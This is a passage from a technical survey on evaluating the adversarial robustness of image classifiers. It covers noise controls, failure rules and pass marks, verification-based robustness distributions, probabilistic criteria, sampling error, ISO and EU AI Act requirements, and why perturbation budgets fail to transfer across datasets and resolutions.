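| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise (σ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
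| Average, without Gaussian noise | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | 81.5% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |

Adversarial training raised average accuracy across corruptions by almost five points, but lowered accuracy by 15 points on contrast and 18 on fog. At the highest contrast level, accuracy was 85.7% with ordinary training, 55.3% with adversarial training and 19.4% with training on noise. A system that scores well against attacks therefore still needs to be tested in the weather and lighting it will meet, and an average over corruptions can hide a large drop on one that matters for that system.

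### Equal size, equal visibility or equal damage?

A comparison between an attack and natural noise has to hold something equal, and the choice determines what the result means.

| Held equal | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | How much does the choice of direction add to the damage? | Whether people would notice either change |
| Visible change | Does one kind of change hurt the model more when both look equally strong to people? | How likely either change is |
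| Loss of accuracy | How much blur or noise costs this model as much as the attack? | Which change is the more serious weakness |

Adversarial perturbations normally degrade a model much more than noise of the same norm, so the gap is informative only when it differs from the expected size. To check this, the tester can find the noise standard deviation σ at which the model's error rate is 1%, multiply it by 2.33, and compare the result with the distance at which an attack finds an error. If the predicted distance is 0.23 and the attack finds an error at 0.2, the gap is about as expected. An error at 0.02 would mean that the model has a weakness that its performance in noise doesn't reveal.

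Even "noise at 8/255" can mean several things. For a CIFAR-10 picture, ignoring the limits of the colour scale, three common choices differ as follows:

| Noise | Typical ℓ2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by exactly 8/255, up or down at random | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| Every value moves by a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255 | 1.00 | 8/255 |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 | 1.74 | about 30/255 |

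Among random-sign, uniform, and Gaussian noise, only random-sign noise, which adds or subtracts the full ℓ∞ budget at every input value, matches the size of an attack that uses its whole budget on every value. Uniform noise within the same budget has a smaller ℓ2 norm, which makes the attack look relatively stronger, and Gaussian noise exceeds the budget on some values.

When people and models do the same job, it is better to compare adversarial perturbations and natural noise at equal visibility. Fawzi and colleagues show a photograph of a cauliflower that a network mistakes for an artichoke after either a full adversarial attack or random noise, but the random noise has to be so much larger that it is plainly visible. Testers who want to compare the two at equal visibility need judgements from viewers, such as the ranges of tolerated corruption that Hu and colleagues measured.

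The matched-drop procedure makes every perturbation reduce accuracy by the same amount. This is useful for comparing training methods, because no perturbation is harder than another at the start. But because the tester sets the size of the drop in advance, it can't be used as evidence of whether attacks or noise do more damage.

### Random noise as a control

Researchers often add a noise test to an attack experiment to check that the attack does more than reduce image quality. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this for detectors of AI-generated images. These detectors pass an image through all or part of an image generator and measure how well the generator reproduces it. The team tested three detectors, DIRE, LaRE² and AEROBLADE, on images from four generators, mixing each generator's images with an equal number of real photographs.

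A 100-step attack at 8/255 with full access to the detector reduced its accuracy to nearly 0% in every case. Attacks built against a different detector, trained on images from a different generator, reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. Under Gaussian noise with the same 8/255 limit, the detector DIRE still had about 85% accuracy on images from the FLUX generator, and the detector LaRE² had about 75%.

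The control shows that, for these two detectors on FLUX, a disturbance of this nominal size isn't enough to explain the collapse. The direction of the perturbation also matters, even when the attacker built it against another detector. Jiang and colleagues also found that, in most settings, the direct attack shifted the internal features a detector relies on more than the transferred attack did, and noise shifted them least.

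The gap between attack and noise doesn't establish that the detectors are unusually fragile. A flat decision boundary gives an attacker an advantage over noise of up to a factor of 672 on pictures with 150,528 values, so almost any classifier should show a wide gap. The noise result is arguably more worrying than the attack result. DIRE is nearly perfect on unaltered pictures from the generator it was trained on, but it lost about 15 points under noise that wasn't designed to fool it.

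The control also cannot distinguish noise from a transferred attack when both reduce a detector to chance accuracy. After a transferred attack, the detectors tended to give every picture the same label, which is right for half of a balanced test set. Given pictures of pure noise, DIRE trained on one generator labelled them all fake, while AEROBLADE labelled them all real. An accuracy of 50% can hide this bias toward one label, so testers should report errors on real and generated pictures separately, under noise as well as under attack.

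Noise can also help expose gradient masking, because a noise test doesn't use gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, while a network trained on noise did much better. A defence that is supposed to move the decision boundary further away but does no better in noise is suspect. Failing to improve in noise doesn't prove masking, however, since the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues withstands small attacks and still does worse in noise.

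The fairest random-noise control for an ℓ∞ attack moves every pixel value up or down at random by the full budget, so that the noise matches the attack in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norm. The control should also use as many random draws per image as the attack uses steps, and count the image as a failure if any draw causes an error. Otherwise a 100-step attack gets 100 chances to find an error, compared with one for the noise. The extra draws won't make noise as damaging as the attack, because even the best of 2,000 moves a linear model's score by only about 3.5 standard deviations, but they separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of knowing the gradient.

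## When does a drop in performance count as a failure?

Two testers can run the same attack on the same model at the same perturbation budget and still report different numbers of failures because they use different failure criteria. A failure criterion consists of a rule for deciding whether the model failed on one input and a pass mark for the whole test set.

### Four rules for one input

Let f(x) be the label that a classifier gives to an input x, y the correct label, and δ any perturbation within the budget. A tester can count the input as a failure if some allowed δ produces:

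- a wrong label, f(x + δ) ≠ y
- a changed label, f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)
- a wrong label t that the attacker chose in advance, f(x + δ) = t
- a harmful label, meaning one that would cause damage given what the input really shows

The table applies these rules to six traffic signs. The attacker wants the model to read "80 limit", and an error is harmful if it could make a car drive too fast or fail to stop.

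| True sign | Label before the attack | Other label the attack can reach | Wrong | Changed | Chosen | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | None | – | – | – | – |
| Stop | Stop | 80 limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 50 limit | 50 limit | 30 limit | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| 30 limit | 30 limit | 50 limit | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| 30 limit | 50 limit | None | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| 80 limit | 50 limit | 80 limit | Yes | Yes | – | – |
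| **Failures** | | | **5** | **4** | **1** | **3** |

The changed-label rule ignores the fifth sign, which the model misreads with or without an attack, and counts the last one as a failure, although the attack corrects a mistake. But the rule needs no correct labels, so an operator can apply it to pictures from a system already in use. The harmful-label rule is the most relevant to a car maker, but someone first has to decide which errors are harmful.

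The attack has to search for the kind of error that the failure rule counts. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may make the model read a 50 limit as a 30 limit and never find the perturbation that makes it read 80. Counting the harmful labels among its results would then understate the danger. Carlini and colleagues recommend using both targeted and untargeted attacks and stating which is which. They also note that some papers count only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. In the table, that leaves four signs, three of which are mislabeled after the attack, so the failure rate is 75% instead of 83%.

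### Four pass marks for a test set

Let A₀ be a model's accuracy without an attack and A(ε) its robust accuracy at budget ε. A pass mark can set:

- a minimum robust accuracy, A(ε)
- a maximum absolute drop, A₀ − A(ε)
- a minimum retained share, A(ε)/A₀
- a minimum for the budget at which accuracy halves, where A(ε) = A₀/2

Suppose two models both have 57% robust accuracy at 8/255:

| | Model A | Model B |
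|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 95% | 76% |
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 57% | 57% |
| Absolute drop | 38 points | 19 points |
| Retained share | 60% | 75% |
| Half the original accuracy | 47.5% | 38% |

Both models pass if the requirement is at least 50% robust accuracy. Only B passes if the requirement is a drop of at most 25 points or a retained share of at least 70%. But B is no better than A under attack and much worse without one, so A is the better choice for most uses.

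B also looks more robust when the models are compared by the budget at which their accuracy halves. If both models lose another 5 percentage points for every 1/255 beyond 8/255, A's accuracy halves to 47.5% at 9.9/255 and B's halves to 38% at 11.8/255. B's halving budget is higher even though the two models are equally accurate at every budget from 8/255 upwards.

The absolute drop and the retained share measure how much damage an attack does to a given model, but as pass criteria they favor models with low initial accuracy. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" has no drop, a retained share of 100% and an accuracy that never halves. Anyone who uses one of these three criteria therefore also needs to set a minimum robust accuracy.

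### Critical ε and robustness distributions

In a test at 8/255, an image that the model first gets wrong at 9/255 counts the same as one it still gets right at 40/255. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, instead look for each image's critical ε, the largest budget at which the network still classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation. The distribution of these values over a set of images is one kind of robustness distribution.

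Bosman and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. The share of the remaining images with a critical ε at or above a given budget is therefore the share of its unperturbed accuracy that the network retains at that budget, and the median critical ε is the budget at which accuracy halves.

Because a failed attack proves nothing, finding a critical ε takes a verifier, a program that tries either to prove that no perturbation within a budget causes an error or to find one that does. The search for MNIST works as follows:

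1. The possible budgets run from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002.
2. The verifier tests two of them in parallel. A proof at the larger budget also covers the smaller one, and an error found at the smaller budget also counts at the larger one, so either result makes the other query unnecessary.
3. The search narrows the range until it has a proof at one budget and an error at the next. With a proof at 0.003 and an error at 0.005, it records 0.003.

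This took an average of 12 queries and almost two hours for each training image.

#### Undecided inputs

Verifiers often run out of time or memory. Suppose one proves that an image is safe at 0.003, doesn't finish at 0.005 or 0.007, and finds an error at 0.009. The critical ε lies between 0.003 and 0.009, so the image is undecided at a budget of 0.006.

The result for a whole test set can also be undecided. If a verifier proves 550 of 1,000 images safe and an attack finds errors for 380, the other 70 are undecided. Robust accuracy is then between 55% and 62%. The model passes a requirement of 50% and fails one of 65%, but whether it meets a requirement of 60% is unknown. For a safety claim, the tester should count undecided images as failures.

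#### What the distributions look like

Bosman and colleagues first examined 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images. Time-outs or similar errors left a wider gap than the grid required in only 61 of the 2,301 searches. The mean critical ε on test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068, far below the usual MNIST budget of 0.3.

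Some of the networks change rank as the budget grows. At 0.012, a budget that researchers often use for verification, one network kept 100% of its correct answers on the training images and another kept 93%. At 0.04, the first kept 49% and the second 66%. The first network's least robust training image had a critical ε of 0.013, so its failures began just above the 0.012 budget.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the critical ε values were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If this holds, a tester can estimate how often rare failures occur from a modest sample. For example, if the median critical ε is 0.05 and its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 3% of images would have a critical ε below 0.02.

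The evidence for this shape is limited. Bosman and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the measured and predicted cumulative shares. With 100 images, the standard version rejects a shape only if that gap exceeds about 14 percentage points, so a distribution could pass and still give a poor estimate of a 3% failure rate. The same test found no significant difference between training and test images. For five networks, it also found no significant difference between the original 100 images and 400 others.

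Adversarial training changed the shape of the distribution. Bosman and colleagues retrained two of the MNIST networks with two adversarial methods each, and on test images the distributions for all four retrained networks departed significantly from log-normal. The log-normal assumption therefore needs checking for robust models.

For harder datasets, verification was often too slow to be conclusive. On one CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, it resolved no queries for 62% of the test images. On a PGD-trained traffic-sign network, the average gap between the largest budget proven robust and the smallest known to allow an error was 0.029, almost as wide as the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). With a pass mark of 8/255, many of those signs could not be classed as a pass or a failure.

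### Tolerating rare failures

Robust accuracy allows no errors within the budget, whereas a probabilistic criterion allows a small share of them. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) credits the approach to Webb and colleagues (2018). The tester chooses a distribution D of random perturbations within the budget and calculates the probability of a correct answer:

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from D

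The input passes if PR(x) ≥ 1 − ρ, where ρ is the tolerance. With ρ = 0.01, the model may fail on up to 1% of the perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a middle way between average-case training, which gives accurate but brittle models, and adversarial training, which is robust but conservative.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods by this criterion. The table shows three of them for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, with random perturbations of up to 0.03 and ρ = 0.01. The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third.

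| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Share of correctly classified images that pass | Share of all test images that pass | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% | about 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 46.3% |

The ordinary network passes the probabilistic test on about 90% of the images it classifies correctly, but AutoAttack makes it misclassify every image. A high probabilistic score is therefore little evidence that a network can withstand attacks.

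Adversarial training ranks first in the third column and last in the fourth. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues exclude misclassified images because a model that sticks to a wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. Counting those images as failures would also avoid treating consistent wrong answers as robust, and it would show the loss of ordinary accuracy. The choice matters less at larger budgets. With noise of up to 0.12, adversarial training has the highest average probability of a correct answer among the three methods, whether or not misclassified images are counted.

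#### When the noise distribution is unknown

The result also depends on D, which testers rarely know. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, replace the single distribution with a set Ω of possible ones and look for the worst:

min over ω in Ω of P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn from ω

Each distribution combines several bell curves, and a small network is trained to adjust the curves to cause as many errors as possible. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at a perturbation size of 16/255, the probability of keeping a correct answer was 97.2% under uniform noise, 76.3% under the worst distribution found, and 0% under AutoAttack.

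If Ω includes every distribution within the budget, one of them puts all its probability on the most harmful perturbation, and the criterion becomes ordinary robust accuracy. The tester therefore has to choose a set of distributions instead of a single noise distribution.

The search can also miss the worst member of the set. In one comparison by Wang and colleagues, a search over distributions that adapt to each picture left 84.2% of correct answers intact, while a search over distributions that ignore the picture left only 73.3%. If the adaptive family can reproduce the simpler distribution, its true minimum is no higher than 73.3%, so the adaptive result is at least 10.9 points too high. The method is stricter than a test with uniform noise, but its result is not a guaranteed lower bound.

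#### Who produces the perturbations?

A tolerance makes sense when nobody is choosing the perturbations. Sensor noise, for example, produces the rare cases that a model gets wrong only by chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications only need the risk to stay below an acceptable level. That level depends on how often the model is used. A camera system that classifies 30 frames a second and fails on 1% of them makes an error about every three seconds.

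An adversary looks for rare failures, using the model's gradients if they are available. Even without gradients, someone who can submit 100 random versions of a picture has a 63% chance of at least one success if each version has a 1% chance. A system that faces attackers should therefore be judged by a worst-case rule. For natural noise, a probabilistic rule is more informative, as long as the noise in the test resembles the noise in use.

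The tolerance also has to be justified, because a higher tolerance inflates the score, as Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees*. They propose reporting the overall probability of a correct answer on a randomly perturbed input, which needs no tolerance. However, this average can't distinguish a model that occasionally fails on every input from one that always fails on a few.

### Sampling error

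Estimating a small failure probability takes many random draws. Mu and Lim criticise an earlier method that used 100 draws per input. If the model fails 2% of the time on an input, there is a 40% chance that 100 draws will show at most one failure and the input will pass at a tolerance of 1%. They recommend an exact binomial test instead. A tester who sees no failures needs 299 draws to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05.

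The choice of test images adds another error. If a model has a measured robust accuracy of p on n randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n )

For 60% on 1,000 images, this is ±3.0 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 63%. A tester who wants to show that a model reaches 60% therefore needs a margin above the pass mark:

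| Test images | Measured accuracy needed to show at least 60% |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 70% |
| 1,000 | about 63% |
| 10,000 | about 61% |

Testers can detect a smaller difference between two models by using the same images for both, because only the images on which the results differ affect the comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 attacked images, model A alone classifies 40 correctly and model B alone classifies 20 correctly. A leads by 2 points, with a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points, so the lead is probably real. If the testers had used a separate set of 1,000 images for each model, the interval would be about ±4.3 points at 60% accuracy, and a 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

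These intervals cover only the luck of the draw, and more images don't correct the overstatement that comes from a weak attack.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

A tester who sees the results before choosing a criterion can nearly always find one that a favoured model passes, without falsifying any numbers. In the earlier example, the maker of model B could use the retained share as the criterion, and the maker of model A could require 90% accuracy without an attack.

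Repeating a test has a similar effect. A model whose true robust accuracy is 58% has about a 10% chance of scoring 60% or more on 1,000 images. If the tester tries five fresh sets of images and reports the best score, the chance rises to 41%.

Carlini and colleagues argue more generally that a claim of robustness is scientific only if some experiment could contradict it. They therefore want every defence to come with a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. An experiment could contradict "at least 60% robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ against an attacker who knows the weights", but not "robust to small changes", because whoever makes the second claim can always call a successful attack too large.

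Before the test, the tester should write down the norm and budget, the rule for when a single input counts as a failure, the attack settings, the number of images, the pass mark, and how to count misclassified and undecided inputs. If the tester needs to see results to choose the pass mark, they should choose it on one set of images and apply it to another.

The threshold for failure has to come from outside the test. It could be based on the consequences of an error, the accuracy of the system the model will replace, or human performance, as in the requirements Hu and colleagues proposed.

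### What standards and law require

The main international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 24029, covers methods of assessing neural networks' robustness. Its parts are at different stages:

| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of existing methods | Technical report, published in March 2021 |
| 2 | Formal methods, such as verification | International standard, published in July 2023 |
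| 3 | Statistical methods | Draft; voting had closed by June 2026 |

The scopes of Parts 1, 2 and 3 do not include a universal perturbation budget or pass mark. ISO (2021) describes Part 1 as background. Part 2 covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties (ISO, 2023), and Part 3 covers the same for statistical methods. ISO (2025) circulated a draft of Part 3 in December 2025 with a warning that it may change without notice and may not be called an International Standard.

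The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a number either. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The appropriate level depends on the system's risks and context. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and that security measures should address adversarial examples.

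The article also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, so more specific guidance may follow. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, these requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Unless benchmarks set them first, each provider will have to choose its own budget, failure rule and pass mark, and explain why they suit its system.

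## Why do thresholds fail to carry over between datasets, input formats and architectures?

A perturbation threshold of 8/255 can be a mild test on one image dataset and a severe one on another, even when both show the same objects. Testers still often copy thresholds from published tests when they evaluate a new system.

### The same pictures with different pixel values

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) changed the pixel values of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images while keeping them recognisable. They trained new networks on each version, some normally and some adversarially, and attacked the adversarially trained networks with PGD at the usual budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

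For MNIST, they smoothed the digits, which surrounds each stroke with grey. For CIFAR-10, they used an operation they call saturation, which pushes each colour value x towards 0 or 1:

x̂ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

Setting p = 2 leaves the image unchanged. At p = 4, neighbouring pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.28 and 0.72, which widens the gap between them from 51/255 to 114/255. A perturbation of 8/255 is 16% of the original gap but 7% of the wider one.

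| Version of the dataset | Ordinary training, unperturbed images | Adversarial training, unperturbed images | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 (paler) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
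| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |

The accuracy of ordinary networks varies by about two percentage points between levels 1 and 16, while robust accuracy varies by 46. If the pass mark is 60% robust accuracy at 8/255, the same training method fails on the original images but passes at level 4.

The CIFAR-10 attack ran for only ten steps, so the reported robust accuracies may be too high. A weak attack can't explain the MNIST result, because Ding and colleagues also trained networks with a method that proves an upper limit on robust error. That limit was 3.0% for the black-and-white digits and 37.7% for the originals.

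Ding and colleagues found a similar effect when they brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images, as a camera might, by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied widely.

A dataset that is harder to classify can be easier to defend. On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary training gave 92.7% accuracy, and adversarial training gave 65.3% accuracy under attack. When Ding and colleagues reduced the images to outlines, accuracy with ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but adversarially trained accuracy under attack rose to 86.6%.

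Scaling a threshold by the distance between classes doesn't reliably adapt it to another dataset. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes, but robust accuracy was 89.6% on smoothed digits, 94.9% on original digits with reduced contrast and 98.5% on black-and-white digits with reduced contrast. They didn't find a full explanation for the differences.

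### A borrowed budget in medicine

In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied nonrobust features in five medical image datasets. These features are patterns that help a network classify an image but that a small perturbation can turn into evidence for another class. The researchers defined "small" with a budget of 4/255 because that value is common for image data. It is the customary budget for ImageNet, but their images were 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10.

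Networks of the same type were trained adversarially on separate datasets, including CT slices of organs and tissue slides. At a perturbation size of 4/255, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 5.8 points on the CT slices, from 73.7% to 67.9%, and by 18.6 points on the tissue slides, from 76.1% to 57.5%. Under a single limit on the acceptable drop, such as ten points, the CT network would pass and the tissue network would fail.

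Mouton and colleagues also repeated the training at 8/255. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell slightly, and the results still supported their main conclusion that networks use nonrobust features and that discouraging this lowers accuracy. Repeating the training makes the conclusion more credible, but it doesn't show that either budget suits medical images. Mouton and colleagues assume a specialist would see no change in the perturbed images, but they report no trial with specialists.

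### Image size and units

When someone enlarges a picture from 32 to 224 pixels a side, the number of values grows by a factor of 49. A change of 8/255 in every value then has these sizes:

| Norm | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 7 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 4,722 | 49 |

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule for d values:

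ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p)

If an ℓ2 budget scales with image width, a budget of 0.5 at 32 pixels becomes 3.5 at 224. Leaving it at 0.5 allows an average change of only 0.33/255 per value instead of 2.3/255. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that this scaling could keep perturbations equally visible because it preserves the signal-to-noise ratio, but they didn't test this with viewers.

Whether the attack comes before or after the enlargement also matters. If an attacker can change only the small file, the budget applies to its 3,072 values, and the changes must still work after the file is enlarged. An attack on the enlarged picture can change 150,528 values and create fine patterns that enlarging a small file could not produce.

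Many networks also normalise their inputs by subtracting a mean m and dividing by a standard deviation s, so a budget of ε becomes ε/s. With s = 0.25, 8/255 = 0.031 becomes 0.126. Confusing the two scales gives a budget four times too small or too large:

| Scale the attack code uses | Budget the tester enters | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.031 | 8/255 |
| Normalised | 0.126 | 8/255 |
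| Normalised | 0.031 | 2/255 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.126 | 32/255 |

The disputed value of 0.1 in the DEEPSEC case also came from preprocessed data. A single paper can use both scales. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues state attack budgets as a percentage of the pixel range but training budgets in normalised units, which readers must multiply by about 0.2 to compare the two.

Some programs normalise each image by its own standard deviation, s. A budget of 0.126 in normalised units is then 3.2/255 for a low-contrast image with s = 0.1 and 9.6/255 for a high-contrast one with s = 0.3. The safest approach is to define the budget on the 0-to-1 scale and make normalisation the first step inside the model.

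#### Clipping and rounding

Normalisation also changes the valid range to which attack code clips values. With m = 0.5 and s = 0.25, black is −2 and white is 2. If the code clips normalised values to between 0 and 1, a dark pixel value of 0.2 becomes mid-grey, a change of about 77/255 caused by the clipping rather than the attack.

Without clipping, an attack can produce invalid pixel values, but this may barely change robust accuracy. When Ding and colleagues let PGD make pixels darker than black or brighter than white, robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 fell from 43.2% to 43.0%. The largest change in their comparison was two percentage points, on black-and-white MNIST.

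Saving an image as an 8-bit file rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which erases changes smaller than 0.5/255 and can push larger ones past the budget. A budget of 0.03 is 7.65/255, so an attack may raise a pixel value from 100 to 107.65, which the file stores as 108, a change of 8/255. Rounding can't push a change past a budget of 8/255, because 8 is a whole number.

Numerical precision can also matter. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), attacks on CLIP, an image encoder trained on pictures with captions, were significantly stronger with 32-bit numbers than with 16-bit numbers.

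#### When an attacker controls only part of the input

Sometimes an attacker can change only some of the values, for example those from one of several sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that the success of PGD then depends on

ε · (m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here m is the number of values the attacker can change, n is the total, and p must be greater than 1. An ℓ∞ attack on a quarter of the values at 8/255 should do about as well as an attack on all of them at 2/255. Restricting an ℓ2 attack to a quarter of the values halves its effective budget. Godfrey and colleagues confirmed the pattern on networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they chose the values at random. An attacker who controls the most influential values could do better than the formula predicts.

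### Why the same ε can do more damage at higher resolution

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues explain how vulnerability could grow with the number of values d:

1. For a small ℓ∞ perturbation, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.
2. Before training, standard practice is to draw the weights at random, with a spread that shrinks as a layer's inputs increase. A typical gradient entry is then proportional to 1/√d.
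3. Adding up d entries of that size gives a total proportional to √d.

Enlarging the input from 32×32 to 224×224 pixels multiplies √d by 7, where d is the input dimension, so the same ℓ∞ budget should raise the loss about seven times as much.

The proof covers networks with random starting weights and the common ReLU activation function, but not networks with residual connections, such as ResNets. To check trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures to up to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. Vulnerability still grew with √d, while ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training weakened the effect and eventually removed it. The attacks were limited to 0.08% of the pixel range, or 0.2/255, so rounding to whole pixel values would erase the perturbations.

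Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, provide data at more realistic budgets. They trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities at three sizes, without adversarial training. This is the share of pictures on which AutoAttack succeeded:

| Side of the picture | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
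|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 10.9% | 27.7% | 68.3% | 99.4% |
| 64 pixels | 28.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 128 pixels | 62.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling the side length of the images roughly halves the perturbation budget needed for the same success rate, as the √d rule predicts. The attack fooled the networks on about 28% of images both at 1/255 with images 32 pixels wide and at 0.5/255 with images 64 pixels wide. Lorenz and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves, and it covers only three networks.

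Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested 192 networks on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and AI-generated images, with sides of 64 to 400 pixels. They measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool a network on 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. From the smallest images to the largest, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 for the most robust networks, whereas the √d rule predicts a factor of 39.

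These results show that higher-resolution networks are easier to fool for a given change per value. The total ℓ2 length, calculated here from the published figures, gives the opposite impression:

| Most robust network for | Typical change per value | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Food, 64 pixels | 4.5/255 | 2.0 |
| Food, 400 pixels | 1.9/255 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, 64 pixels | 2.2/255 | 0.9 |
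| AI-generated images, 400 pixels | 0.4/255 | 1.2 |

A tester would conclude that higher resolution improves robustness if they keep the ℓ2 budget fixed, but that it reduces robustness if they keep the change per input value fixed.

The cause is still unresolved. Some theories attribute it to the geometry of high-dimensional data, but they assume that each class spreads over much of the space of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real classes occupy a tiny share of that space, and that this share shrinks as resolution rises, so these theories make no useful prediction here. Shrinking the images is not a remedy. On a 12-class version of ImageNet, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues got a better balance of accuracy and robustness with adversarial training on full-size images than on reduced ones.

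### Is AutoAttack at 8/255 too strong?

Lorenz and colleagues argue that RobustBench's main test, AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, is a poor guide to practical robustness because the perturbations are so large that a simple detector can catch them, and because results from small images don't carry over to larger ones.

Their detector splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform, then uses the strength of each pattern to label the picture clean or attacked. They score an attack by the share of pictures on which it fools the network and escapes the detector:

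undetected success = success rate × share of attacks the detector misses

On CIFAR-10, the rate of undetected success was 0% for AutoAttack at 8/255, 53% for the minimum-norm attack DeepFool and 43% for an attack by Carlini and Wagner.

This comparison mostly shows that small perturbations are harder to detect. The network had no adversarial training, so tiny changes were enough to fool it. The two minimum-norm attacks searched for such changes, while AutoAttack could use its whole budget. Tiny changes usually fail against the robust models that RobustBench ranks. Lorenz and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to evade it, and their score doesn't count false alarms. If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the published figures imply that the detector flagged about 8% of the clean ones.

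Results from small pictures may not carry over to larger ones, and the direction of the change depends on the perturbation budget. On the celebrity photographs, the share of attacks that succeeded undetected at 8/255 fell from 22% at 32 pixels to 0% at 128. At 1/255 it rose from 15% to 53%, because the detector performed close to chance at every size and the attack succeeded on more of the larger pictures.

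Croce and colleagues designed RobustBench to measure the robustness of models as accurately as a reasonable amount of computing allows, not to imitate an attacker who must stay hidden. They invite further tests with attacks adapted to each defence.

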